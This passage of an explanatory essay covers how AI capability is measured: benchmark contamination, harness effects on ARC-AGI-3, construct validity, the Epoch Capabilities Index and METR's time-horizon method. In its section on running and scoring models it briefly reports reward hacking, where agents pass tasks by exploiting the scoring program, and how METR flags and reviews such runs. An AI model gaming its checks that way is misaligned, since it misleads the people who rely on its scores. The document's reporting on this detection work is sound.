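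Testing with reworded questions failed to detect models that had been trained on those same rewordings, and only newly written questions revealed the problem. The models' accuracy on the new questions was 33.4 points lower than on the versions they had seen, again relative to a clean model.

### Harness effects

A score can also be low because of the harness, the software around the model. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to how the official harness handled memory. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest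 part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of cutting them off, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

Percentage scores on ARC-AGI-3 measure how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, not the share of games solved. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

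GPT-6 Astra's two scores in September, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from a similar pair of harnesses. ARC Prize ran each at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

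The two headline figures are the best results in each column, at different levels of effort. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% with context management. Even with no reasoning effort, it did far better with context management than it did in the standard harness at maximum effort, so on these games keeping track of earlier discoveries mattered more than thinking longer about each move.

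The standard harness measures how well a model plays with the same minimal interface as every other model, so its scores are the right ones for comparing companies or dates. The other harness measures what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it, which is closer to what customers use. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% on that harness with Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

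OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings it recommends to customers. ARC Prize now publishes both figures. This seems the better solution, because a shared harness can hide what a model can do, while custom harnesses make it hard to compare rival models. ARC Prize also says that even a score of 99.9% doesn't show general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

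### Tasks that are cheap to mark

Even a well-designed benchmark run in a fair harness covers only the kinds of task its makers had the resources to grade. Lee notes that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily verified results. In real workplaces, tasks often depend on other people, goals may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the work was done well.

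A program that can mark a test can also mark practice problems, so developers can train models on millions of checkable tasks. This concentrates training on the kinds of task that benchmarks use, and scores can rise faster than ability at other work. Developers can also choose ordinary training text to suit a benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes training a small classifier to recognise documents that resemble benchmark questions, then keeping the top-scoring 10% of the text. This can raise scores even if no test questions leak into the training data.

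Testing a model on new questions similar to a benchmark's can help show whether it has memorised the answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which scores dropped significantly on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. They think contamination has probably contributed to rising GSM8K scores. OpenAI's scores on FrontierMath's hidden problems showed no such drop. But a model with a lot of practice at one type of problem will also do well on new examples of it, whether or not the model has improved at anything else.

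In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) compared small open mathematics models with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason better. On published scores, the trained versions led the original 7-billion-parameter model by 27 percentage points on average. Wang and Heckel then let every model practise before the test. Each model trained first on one question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's other questions without answers, with a reward for giving the answer that most of its own attempts agreed on. After this practice, the average gap almost vanished.

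Most of the reported gain therefore seems to have come from familiarity with the type of task. Although practice is a form of training, it probably taught the original model little new mathematics, because the only outside information the model received was a single worked answer, and models did almost equally well on questions they had not practised on. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the output of a stronger model, kept its lead. The experiments show that a score on a maths test can rise by 27 points with little change in mathematical ability. They used small models and mostly mathematics, so they don't show how much of the largest models' progress comes from familiarity.

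### Whether tests measure what their names suggest

A benchmark has high construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed how carefully researchers establish this. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, starting in 2018 or 2020, depending on the conference, and ending in 2024. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search and to 522 with a language model. A team of 29 experts then chose 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

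Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one area. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of concepts with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% scored responses at least partly by exact match with a stored answer. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and about half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

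One example in the review is AIME, an American school mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle large numbers. The review also has weaknesses. Two experts independently assessed 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it counts risky practices without measuring how much they distort scores.

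Desai and colleagues used models' results to check whether tests measure the abilities they are meant to measure. If reasoning tests measure reasoning and knowledge tests measure knowledge, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. In their data, rankings were often just as similar across the two groups as within them. This may be partly because models with more general ability do better at both, an effect the researchers did not separate out. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, whether two tests were scored the same way predicted similar rankings better than whether they were meant to measure the same ability.

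BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. In one example, a model reads only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

### Whether flawed tests still rank models correctly

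Defenders of benchmarks can reply that most users only want to know which model is better, and that flaws affecting all models equally don't change the order. In one of several studies that support this, Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on four short-answer benchmarks, using the original questions and then reworded ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 means an identical order, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written questions, the correlation was still 0.972. Their method could detect cheating, because a model deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions fell 17 places when the questions were reworded.

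Correcting faulty questions has a similarly small effect on rankings. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's collection of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose across the board while the order stayed broadly the same. In image recognition, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that removing wrongly labelled ImageNet pictures didn't change the ranking of 34 models. But the order changed drastically when the models were scored on only the mislabelled pictures, using corrected labels. *BenchMarker* (2026) tested ten models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Removing contaminated questions didn't change the order, but removing badly written ones moved some models by up to two places, more than chance would explain.

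The reply holds best for large groups of models that differ a lot in quality. A shift of three places hardly affects a correlation across 47 models, but among the top five it could decide which one a company buys. Xiao and Cheng's models are also old, mostly from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generations, and their tests involved no agents or harnesses. Rankings can also change when some models have had more training for a benchmark than others. Wang and Heckel found that two maths benchmarks ranked the same models very differently until every model had been trained for each benchmark.

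Tracking progress requires knowing how much better this year's model is than last year's, but a correct ranking shows only that it is better. Flaws that are harmless when comparing models of the same age can also distort a trend, because newer models are more likely to have been trained on an old test's questions. Xiao and Cheng tried to measure this effect by comparing models released before and after each benchmark, but for nine of the 11 benchmarks in one dataset, no model was old enough to rule out such exposure. Faulty questions are easier to deal with, provided testers still have access to the older models. After correcting FrontierMath, Epoch AI reran some earlier models on the new version so their scores could be compared with those of later models.

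## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Rerunning older models helps when a single test has been corrected, but no single test covers the whole period. In Epoch AI's results, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of harder contest problems. GPT-5 scored 87% on the contest problems, and GSM8K would be far too easy for it. Comparing the two models requires working out how much harder the contest problems are than GSM8K.

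### How overlapping tests make one scale

Exam boards have the same problem when students take different exams in different years. One solution is *item response theory*, a family of statistical methods that estimate the difficulty of test items and the ability of test-takers together, based on who solved which items. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford text, describes it as psychology's way of separating true ability from test difficulty.

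Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI. Three of the five researchers work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. Their formula is the curve from the saturation example above with a slope added:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise around that point, so a benchmark with a steep slope goes from very hard to nearly solved over a small range of ability. Epoch AI compares putting models and benchmarks on the same scale to chess, where puzzles can have Elo ratings just as players do.

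In an invented example of how benchmarks are joined, an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and a middle model took both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | not taken | 62% |

For now, we assume that both tests have a slope of 1 and set the easy test's difficulty to 0. Rearranging the formula gives *C* − *D* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score. The old model scored 50% on the easy test, so its ability is 0, and the middle model scored 88%, so its ability is about 2. The middle model scored only 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is about 1 above the model's ability, or about 3. The new model scored 62% on the hard test, so its ability is about 0.5 above that test's difficulty, or about 3.5.

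All three models are now on one scale, although the old and new ones were never run on the same test. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 97% for the new model on the easy test and about 5% for the old one on the hard test.

The assumption about slopes matters a lot. If the hard test's slope were 0.5, the same four scores would put the hard test at 4 and the new model at 5. The table doesn't have enough data to show which slope is right, but scores from a fourth model that took both tests could. If that model scored 95% on the easy test, it should score about 50% on the hard one with a slope of 1, but only 38% with a slope of 0.5.

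Ho and colleagues had far more overlap in their data, which covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 possible pairs, or about a fifth. The fit has one unknown for each model and two for each benchmark, 255 in all, so there were about five scores for every unknown. A computer starts with every model and benchmark at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts these numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This usually takes a few seconds.

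The calculation still works when the table has empty cells, but two groups of models can go on one scale only if a chain of shared models and benchmarks connects them. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A direct link between two benchmarks can also be too weak to be much use. In one early edition of Epoch AI's data, only five models had scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and none of them scored above 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. These two benchmarks have to be connected mostly through others of intermediate difficulty.

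Even a complete table of scores would not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reading, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an estimated ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has one of 2.65.

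The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the rise in ability over time is a result of the fit rather than an assumption. The fit also predicts scores fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this method for its public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index launched with nearly 40 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Overview* now gives the number as 41. Its scale is set by two models instead of a benchmark, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

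In 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian fit, partly to get better-justified uncertainty estimates (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new fit finds a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. The published ECI is the average of that range, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). The fit also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, since scores near either end change little with ability.

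The table lists some models that led the index when they came out. All but the last two values come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
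| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | 167 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 2026 | 174 | – |

The newest value comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter. The series rose about 48 points in under four years, mostly after September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared.

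The intervals matter when two models are close. In June ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, 161 to 160. But the two models' intervals in the September data are almost identical, so a lead that small is very weak evidence of which model is better. The intervals show the uncertainty in each model's position relative to the two fixed models, so those two have none, although their abilities aren't known exactly either.

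### What ten points mean

A ten-point rise in ECI changes scores more on some benchmarks than on others, because each benchmark has its own slope. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, the 2019 set of grid puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

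Gaining ten points multiplies a model's odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by e^(10*α*), which is about 2.2 for WeirdML and about 8 for ARC-AGI. A model has to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% success on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI.

Where the ten points fall on the scale also matters. An earlier edition of the index listed three models at roughly ten-point intervals, with their scores on two mathematics tests. The FrontierMath scores are for Tiers 1–3, not Tier 4.

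| Model and setting | ECI in that edition | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 140.5 | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 150.0 | 87% | 25% |

Over the first ten points on the common scale, a model went from failing nearly all the contest problems to solving most of them. Over the next ten, its score on the contest problems rose by only 10 percentage points, because few problems were left to solve, while its score on FrontierMath rose by 14. Someone who followed only the contest problems would have thought progress had slowed sharply.

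The index can also be translated into human time. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the ECI launched, so ten points would mean tasks that take people about four times as long. Ho and colleagues had found that their ability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to check. This is a decent match, but they call such translations "fairly speculative". The five-point rule also describes models from 2025 and earlier, so it may not hold at a score of 174.

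### Weaknesses of a single index

Many people's first objection to the ECI is that nobody can say what a point is. Epoch AI agrees that a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. The scale has no natural zero, so a model at 160 isn't twice as able as one at 80. Epoch AI does claim that the scale is linear, and that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

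The claim that ten-point gains are equal anywhere on the scale depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. One could stretch the top half of the scale, change the shape of the curve to match, and predict exactly the same scores, so the data alone can't show that the claim is true. Any such stretching would keep the models in the same order but would bend a straight trend line.

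The choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem. Every test in the index must give a score between 0 and 1, which excludes contests such as WebDev Arena that rank models by Elo ratings. Ho and colleagues say that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks often lack realism and cover only part of economically useful work. The ECI is therefore also biased towards tasks that are easy to mark.

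The fit uses one overall score per benchmark, because results for individual questions often aren't available. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make the same questions count about twice as much. So the weight that mathematics gets depends partly on how many separate mathematics tests people have published.

Ho and colleagues reply that users can choose their own benchmarks or give more weight to the ones they trust. This is true, and anyone can try it because the code is public. But it only helps if enough models have been tested on those benchmarks. The method can't make up for a shortage of benchmarks on, say, managing a project for a month.

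Combining benchmarks doesn't remove the effects of training for them, either. The formula gives each benchmark a single fixed difficulty, so if training has made an old benchmark easier for later models, some of that gain will be counted as higher ability. Errors specific to one benchmark may average out over 41, but the effect of all developers tending to train for benchmarks will not.

Epoch AI accepts that some models' values may be too high for this reason. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, these models are further behind the best closed ones than the index suggests. Companies may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the organization runs its own tests as well and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish unflattering results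 too. This reduces the effect of selective reporting but doesn't address training for benchmarks.

Past values also change. In the invented example, once results from a fourth model show that the hard test has a slope of 0.5, the new model's ability changes from 3.5 to 5, even though nobody has retested it. Changes in the real index are usually smaller. Claude Fable 5 rose from 161 in June to 162.5 in September, and GPT-5.5 Pro from 160 to 161.7. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 in an earlier edition to 153.1. GPT-4 has been at 125.7, 125.8 and 126.2.

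Epoch AI explains that it fits all the data together, so new results can shift every value slightly. That is a reasonable tradeoff for using all the evidence, and these particular changes are well within the 90% intervals. But a rate of progress should be calculated from a single edition of the data. For example, the scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 come from announcements two months apart, so re-estimation could account for part of the seven-point gap between them.

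Saturation can affect the index too. The ECI has no maximum, but it can separate the best models only if some benchmarks are still hard for them. Ho and colleagues also think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet.

A single score doesn't show where a model is stronger or weaker. In the earlier edition, Claude Opus 4 with extended thinking scored 139.9 overall and o3-mini scored 140.5, but on the contest problems they scored 60% and 77%. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken. Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

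Their paper cites Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found that two numbers per model capture most of the variation in scores. The first is roughly the general ability that the ECI measures. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. One number therefore summarizes most models well, but it is a poor guide for someone who needs a particular skill.

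Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as the general one. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. An index for one field needs only two benchmarks, so it can be much more sensitive to a flaw in either. The separate indices also can't show strengths in fields that the benchmarks don't cover. A highly specialised model may get a low general ECI even if it is excellent in its own field.

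## Measuring AI by how long its tasks take people

Unlike an ECI score, METR's time horizon has a familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. Educational testers had the same idea earlier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives the example of the Lexile Framework for reading, which also ties an abstract ability score to something familiar. The drawback is that someone has to find out how long people take on every task.

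### Ngo's forerunner

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo had already suggested grading AI by the time experts need. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and Ngo argued against treating it as a single threshold. He called a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each.

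A 1-second AGI would have to recognise objects in pictures and judge whether a sentence is grammatical. A 1-hour AGI would have to sit exams, write short articles and give legal opinions. Ngo's examples for a 1-month AGI include founding a startup and writing a new operating system. A 1-year AGI would have to do basically everything, because people can almost always split longer projects into parts. He thought the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs.

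Nobody could test a system against most experts on most cognitive tasks. METR kept Ngo's unit, the time a task takes people, but tested only software and research engineering tasks and required only a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour time horizon may therefore be far from a 1-hour AGI.

### The tasks

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR first published the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, uses 170 tasks from three collections.

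**Software Atomic Actions (SWAA)** has 66 single-step tasks that each take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, people take about 3 seconds to pick which of the files run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md is a shell script (a list of commands for the computer). METR wrote SWAA because the oldest models failed everything longer. GPT-3 solved 65% of the SWAA tasks and none of the longer ones, so without SWAA the trend could not have started before 2023. METR finished writing the tasks before seeing any model attempt them, to avoid favouring one model over another.

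**Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks (HCAST)** supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from 1 minute to 30 hours. In a one-minute task, the solver finds a simple fact on Wikipedia. In a 56-minute task, the solver writes a program to convert data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, the solver tries to make a program that tests trading strategies 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it to run on a graphics processor.

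RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. In one, the solver must restore as much performance as possible to a language model whose internal table of words is in the wrong order.

Kwa and colleagues describe ten-minute tasks as the easiest meaningful steps of a real software project, and one-hour tasks as roughly the shortest that could be worth paying for on their own. There is a gap in length between the longest SWAA tasks and most HCAST tasks, which take people more than four minutes. GPT-3.5's horizon, about 36 seconds, falls inside that gap, so METR had few tasks of the right length to measure it.

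### Timing people

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and worked in the same environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens. On HCAST, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds, which can be longer than the task. In total, METR used over 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours.

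When several people succeed at a task, METR combines their times using the *geometric mean*. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times. If they take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow attempt, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicted the models' results better. According to METR, ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer.

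In RE-Bench, people have a fixed eight hours, and METR records how good a result they reach rather than how long they take. The people could use AI tools, so the human standard on these tasks may be a little high.

Only successful attempts count towards the human time. On HCAST and RE-Bench, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. Leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have taken longest are the most likely to give up. METR accepted this bias because many of the failures were poor evidence of how hard the task was. Some people lacked the right expertise, and the pay scheme encouraged others to give up early for a task where they expected to earn more.

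Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the human contractors as if they were another model, counting their failures. It was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers this figure artificially low, for the reasons above. Even so, a model with a two-hour horizon is not simply equivalent to a person working for two hours, because the human times come only from people who succeeded.

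For some tasks, METR has no usable human times and relies on an estimate. The original suite had 21 such tasks, about one in eight. In the later suite of 228 tasks, people typically made about four attempts per task, but Nguyen and Fithian report that METR uses an expert's estimate for 29% of tasks. Most of the estimates are for the longest tasks, which are the most expensive to time. Tasks that take eight hours or more matter most for the newest models, but METR timed people on only five of those 31 tasks.

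To see how much familiarity with the code matters, METR compared how long its contractors and the maintainers took to fix several real issues in one of its own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One bug that caused a missing-file error took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. Part of the difference is the time newcomers spend getting oriented. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

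### Running and scoring the models

METR then gives the same tasks to agents. In the paper, most models used a simple harness that let them run Python code and command-line instructions. The model o1 struggled with tools, so METR gave it a harness in which it proposed six actions at each step, scored them and carried out the best one. Each model attempted each task about eight times, while METR's current procedure uses six attempts.

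A program scores every attempt, and METR converts the result into a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only those two outcomes, but others give a continuous score, such as one based on how fast code runs. On HCAST, an agent passes if it reaches the target score given to the human contractors. On RE-Bench, it has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Using continuous scores instead of pass marks would raise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon from about one hour to nearly two. METR thinks this overstates recent models' abilities, because on most tasks it is easier to average half of the available score than to match human performance half the time.

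METR also looks for *reward hacking*, where an agent passes a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and people review those runs and correct the scores. METR says the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model, partly because the testing software breaks and some runs have to start again.

### From results to a time horizon

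METR now has a human time for each task and a set of passes and failures for each model. It summarises a model's results with a curve that relates its chance of success to human time:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β*·log2(*t*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds and *t* is the number of minutes the task takes a person. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, or the log-odds. On the right, log2(*t*) is the number of times one minute has to double to reach *t*, so it is 6 for a 64-minute task. *α* is the log-odds for a one-minute task, and *β* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task gets twice as long.

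This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people, while the ECI estimates difficulty from models' benchmark scores. METR also gives each model its own slope, *β*, whereas the ECI has one slope per benchmark. Because the difficulties are already set, METR can fit each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the horizons of older ones, though it can change their ECI scores.

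METR chooses the *α* and *β* that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely. Some tasks come in families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can do one can often do the others. To keep large families from dominating, METR gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* = 0.5. The odds are then 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log2(*t*) = *α*/*β*.

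Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and *β* = 0.6. Since log2(240) is about 7.91, *α* is 0.6 × 7.91, or about 4.74. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386. The formula becomes 1.386 = 4.74 − 0.6·log2(*t*), which gives log2(*t*) ≈ 5.6 and *t* ≈ 48 minutes. The model therefore succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, but reaches 80% only on tasks that take about 48 minutes or less. The same curve predicts success on 77% of one-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks.

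The same calculation, run in reverse, gives *β* from a model's 50% and 80% horizons. When METR first published results for Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, or about 3.42 doublings. The log-odds of success change by 1.386 over those doublings, so *β* = 1.386/3.42, or about 0.4. Each doubling of task length therefore cut Opus 4.5's odds of success by about a third. With *β* = 0.6, it would cut them by 45%.

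In the original paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* between about 0.54 and 0.69. The curve for Opus 4.5 was flatter. At least according to the fit, it did better on long tasks and worse on short ones than a model with the same 50% horizon and a typical slope would.

Values of *β* from different sources may not be comparable. METR (2026) writes the formula with the natural logarithm of human time instead of log2, which makes *β* about 1.44 times as large. A *β* of 0.6 here is 0.87 in METR's version, but the horizons are identical.

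The 80% horizon is also not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because both come from the same fitted curve. Two numbers determine that curve, so results on long tasks affect its predictions for short ones. If a new model improved only on very long tasks, its curve would become flatter, and its 80% horizon could fall even though it hadn't become worse at any task.

### The trend line

The last step is to plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against the model's announcement date and fit a straight line. For the leading models released between 2019 and early 2025, the line gives a doubling time of 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days.

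A quick check using only the first and last models gives a doubling time of about 6.3 months. GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2 seconds in February 2019, and the paper puts o3 at 110 minutes in April 2025. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings, in 74 months. The fitted line is slightly less steep because o3 lies above it.

The 80% horizons are shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, once every 204 days. Some errors in the human times wouldn't affect this rate either. If every task actually took people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same.

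Errors that affect short and long tasks differently can change the slope. This seems to have happened when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using time estimates from the developers who screened its problems. They used 3.9 minutes as the typical time for repairs estimated at under 15 minutes, but the four such repairs that METR timed had a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes. If the estimates for easy tasks are too low, the measured horizons of weak models, which mostly solve easy tasks, will be too short. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but only 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while the stronger o1 had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes, respectively. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. METR suspects that the low estimates explain part of the difference.

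### Results up to May 2026

METR kept adding models through 2025. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August, and Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 4 hours 49 minutes, though its 95% range ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. By then the best models could do so many of the tasks that the suite needed harder ones.

METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was easy to exploit. The new suite has 228 tasks: 66 from SWAA, 157 from HCAST and 5 from RE-Bench. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source testing system from the UK AI Security Institute, but found that this affected the horizons much less than the new tasks did.

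METR measured 14 models again on a new suite of tasks. The time horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. These changes make the trend steeper. Over the 32 months between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the original suite, doubling every 5.6 months, and 91-fold on the new one, doubling every 5.0 months. The models were the same in both cases, but METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

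METR's own trend lines, which use all the models in each period, changed in the same direction. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. It stayed at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so that line combines old measurements for those three models with new ones for the rest.

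In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the fit. Its software had penalised steep curves when fitting the data. This kind of penalty, called *regularisation*, is a common way to stop a fit from following random noise, but here it made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so its curve drops to 50% only towards the longest tasks. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which made the horizons of strong models too long. The same error tended to make the horizons of weak models too short.

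The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR's February estimate of about 14 and a half hours for Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 11 hours 59 minutes.

The table shows 50% horizons from all three stages. Only values in the same column are directly comparable.

| Model | Released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1, before correction | Time Horizon 1.1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
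| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 2 sec | – | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 sec | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Mar 2022 | 36 sec | – | – |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | – |
| GPT-4 (later version) | Nov 2023 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | – |
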